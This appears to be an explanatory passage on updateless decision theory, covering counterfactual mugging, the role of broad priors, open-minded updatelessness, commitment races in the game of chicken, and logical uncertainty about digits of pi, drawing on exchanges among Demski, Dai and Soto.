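Fixed weights are a problem if they are bad. Demski's example is an agent whose prior gives some weight to a world of lizards who approve of updating and richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. If the prior gives this world a weight of 1%, refusing is the better policy whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than 0.99 × $4,950 / 0.01 = $490,050. The agent then refuses even if it has spent its whole life on Earth and is certain that it will never meet a lizard.

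Dai replied that an ordinary Bayesian agent can have a similar problem. If its prior gives enough weight to a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, it will never eat an apple. Demski accepted this but thought UDT's problem is harder to fix. An agent that updates can lose confidence in a strange hypothesis as evidence comes in, whereas UDT always uses the initial weight. Dai also saw no problem with paying Omega every week.

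The example matters because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. When people say that UDT solves counterfactual mugging, they assume that the agent already knows which problem it faces and that nothing else in its prior interferes. As LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* puts it, UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

A broad prior could also undermine the argument from consistency, which assumes that an updateless agent would never want to rewrite itself. Demski knows of no theorem that establishes this, and expects that an agent with a broad enough prior would rewrite itself. A reply to Demski gives another reason to doubt the assumption. A person's decision about how to program a machine is correlated mostly with the decisions of other people, but if the machine faces the same question a thousand years later, its decision may be correlated mostly with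 those of other machines. The person and the machine could then favour different answers even if neither updates on anything.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose a compromise for agents that become aware of a possibility they had not thought of. Such an agent revises its prior to include the possibility and reevaluates its plan using the revised prior. An agent that had never imagined anything like Omega could then take Omega into account and still give the coin even odds.

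Demski would also let an agent revise its prior as it learns which prior it should have. Suppose people want an AI to use the human prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and then use only that one.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, doubts there is a general way to separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Someone might punish an agent for revising its prior, just as Omega in effect punishes it for taking account of the coin. An agent risks such punishment if it updates, but can't correct its early mistakes if it doesn't. Demski answered that paying Omega a limited number of times would give the agent some of the benefits of both updating and not updating. Soto replied that the agent still has to choose between the two on each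 occasion.

The danger is greater when two updateless agents meet. Suppose they play chicken, driving straight at each other. If one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they crash and get −20 each. An agent that waits to see what its opponent does is easy to exploit, because an opponent who knows this will keep going. So each has a reason to commit before learning more. If each starts out 95% confident that the other will swerve, driving straight is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 and swerving is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so both commit to driving straight and they crash.

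### Facts the agent could have worked out

Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain distant digit of π is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and pays, as it does for a coin. If it has calculated the digit, and the mathematical intuition it uses to compare policies includes the result, paying just loses it $100. It would pay only if it went back to what it believed before the calculation.

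An agent that expects to play this game therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit, although knowing it might be useful for something else. Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. That is a good answer for an agent with unlimited computing power, but a limited one can't plan its response to every discovery in advance.

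It is also unclear how much mathematics the prior should leave out. If the agent should disregard a distant digit of π, perhaps it should also disregard the third digit, or the fact that 7 is prime. But an agent that disregards more mathematics is less able to work out the consequences of any policy. Dai counts this among several problems that have stayed open for years. Dai at first thought UDT was a clear advance, but is no longer sure it is on the right track.
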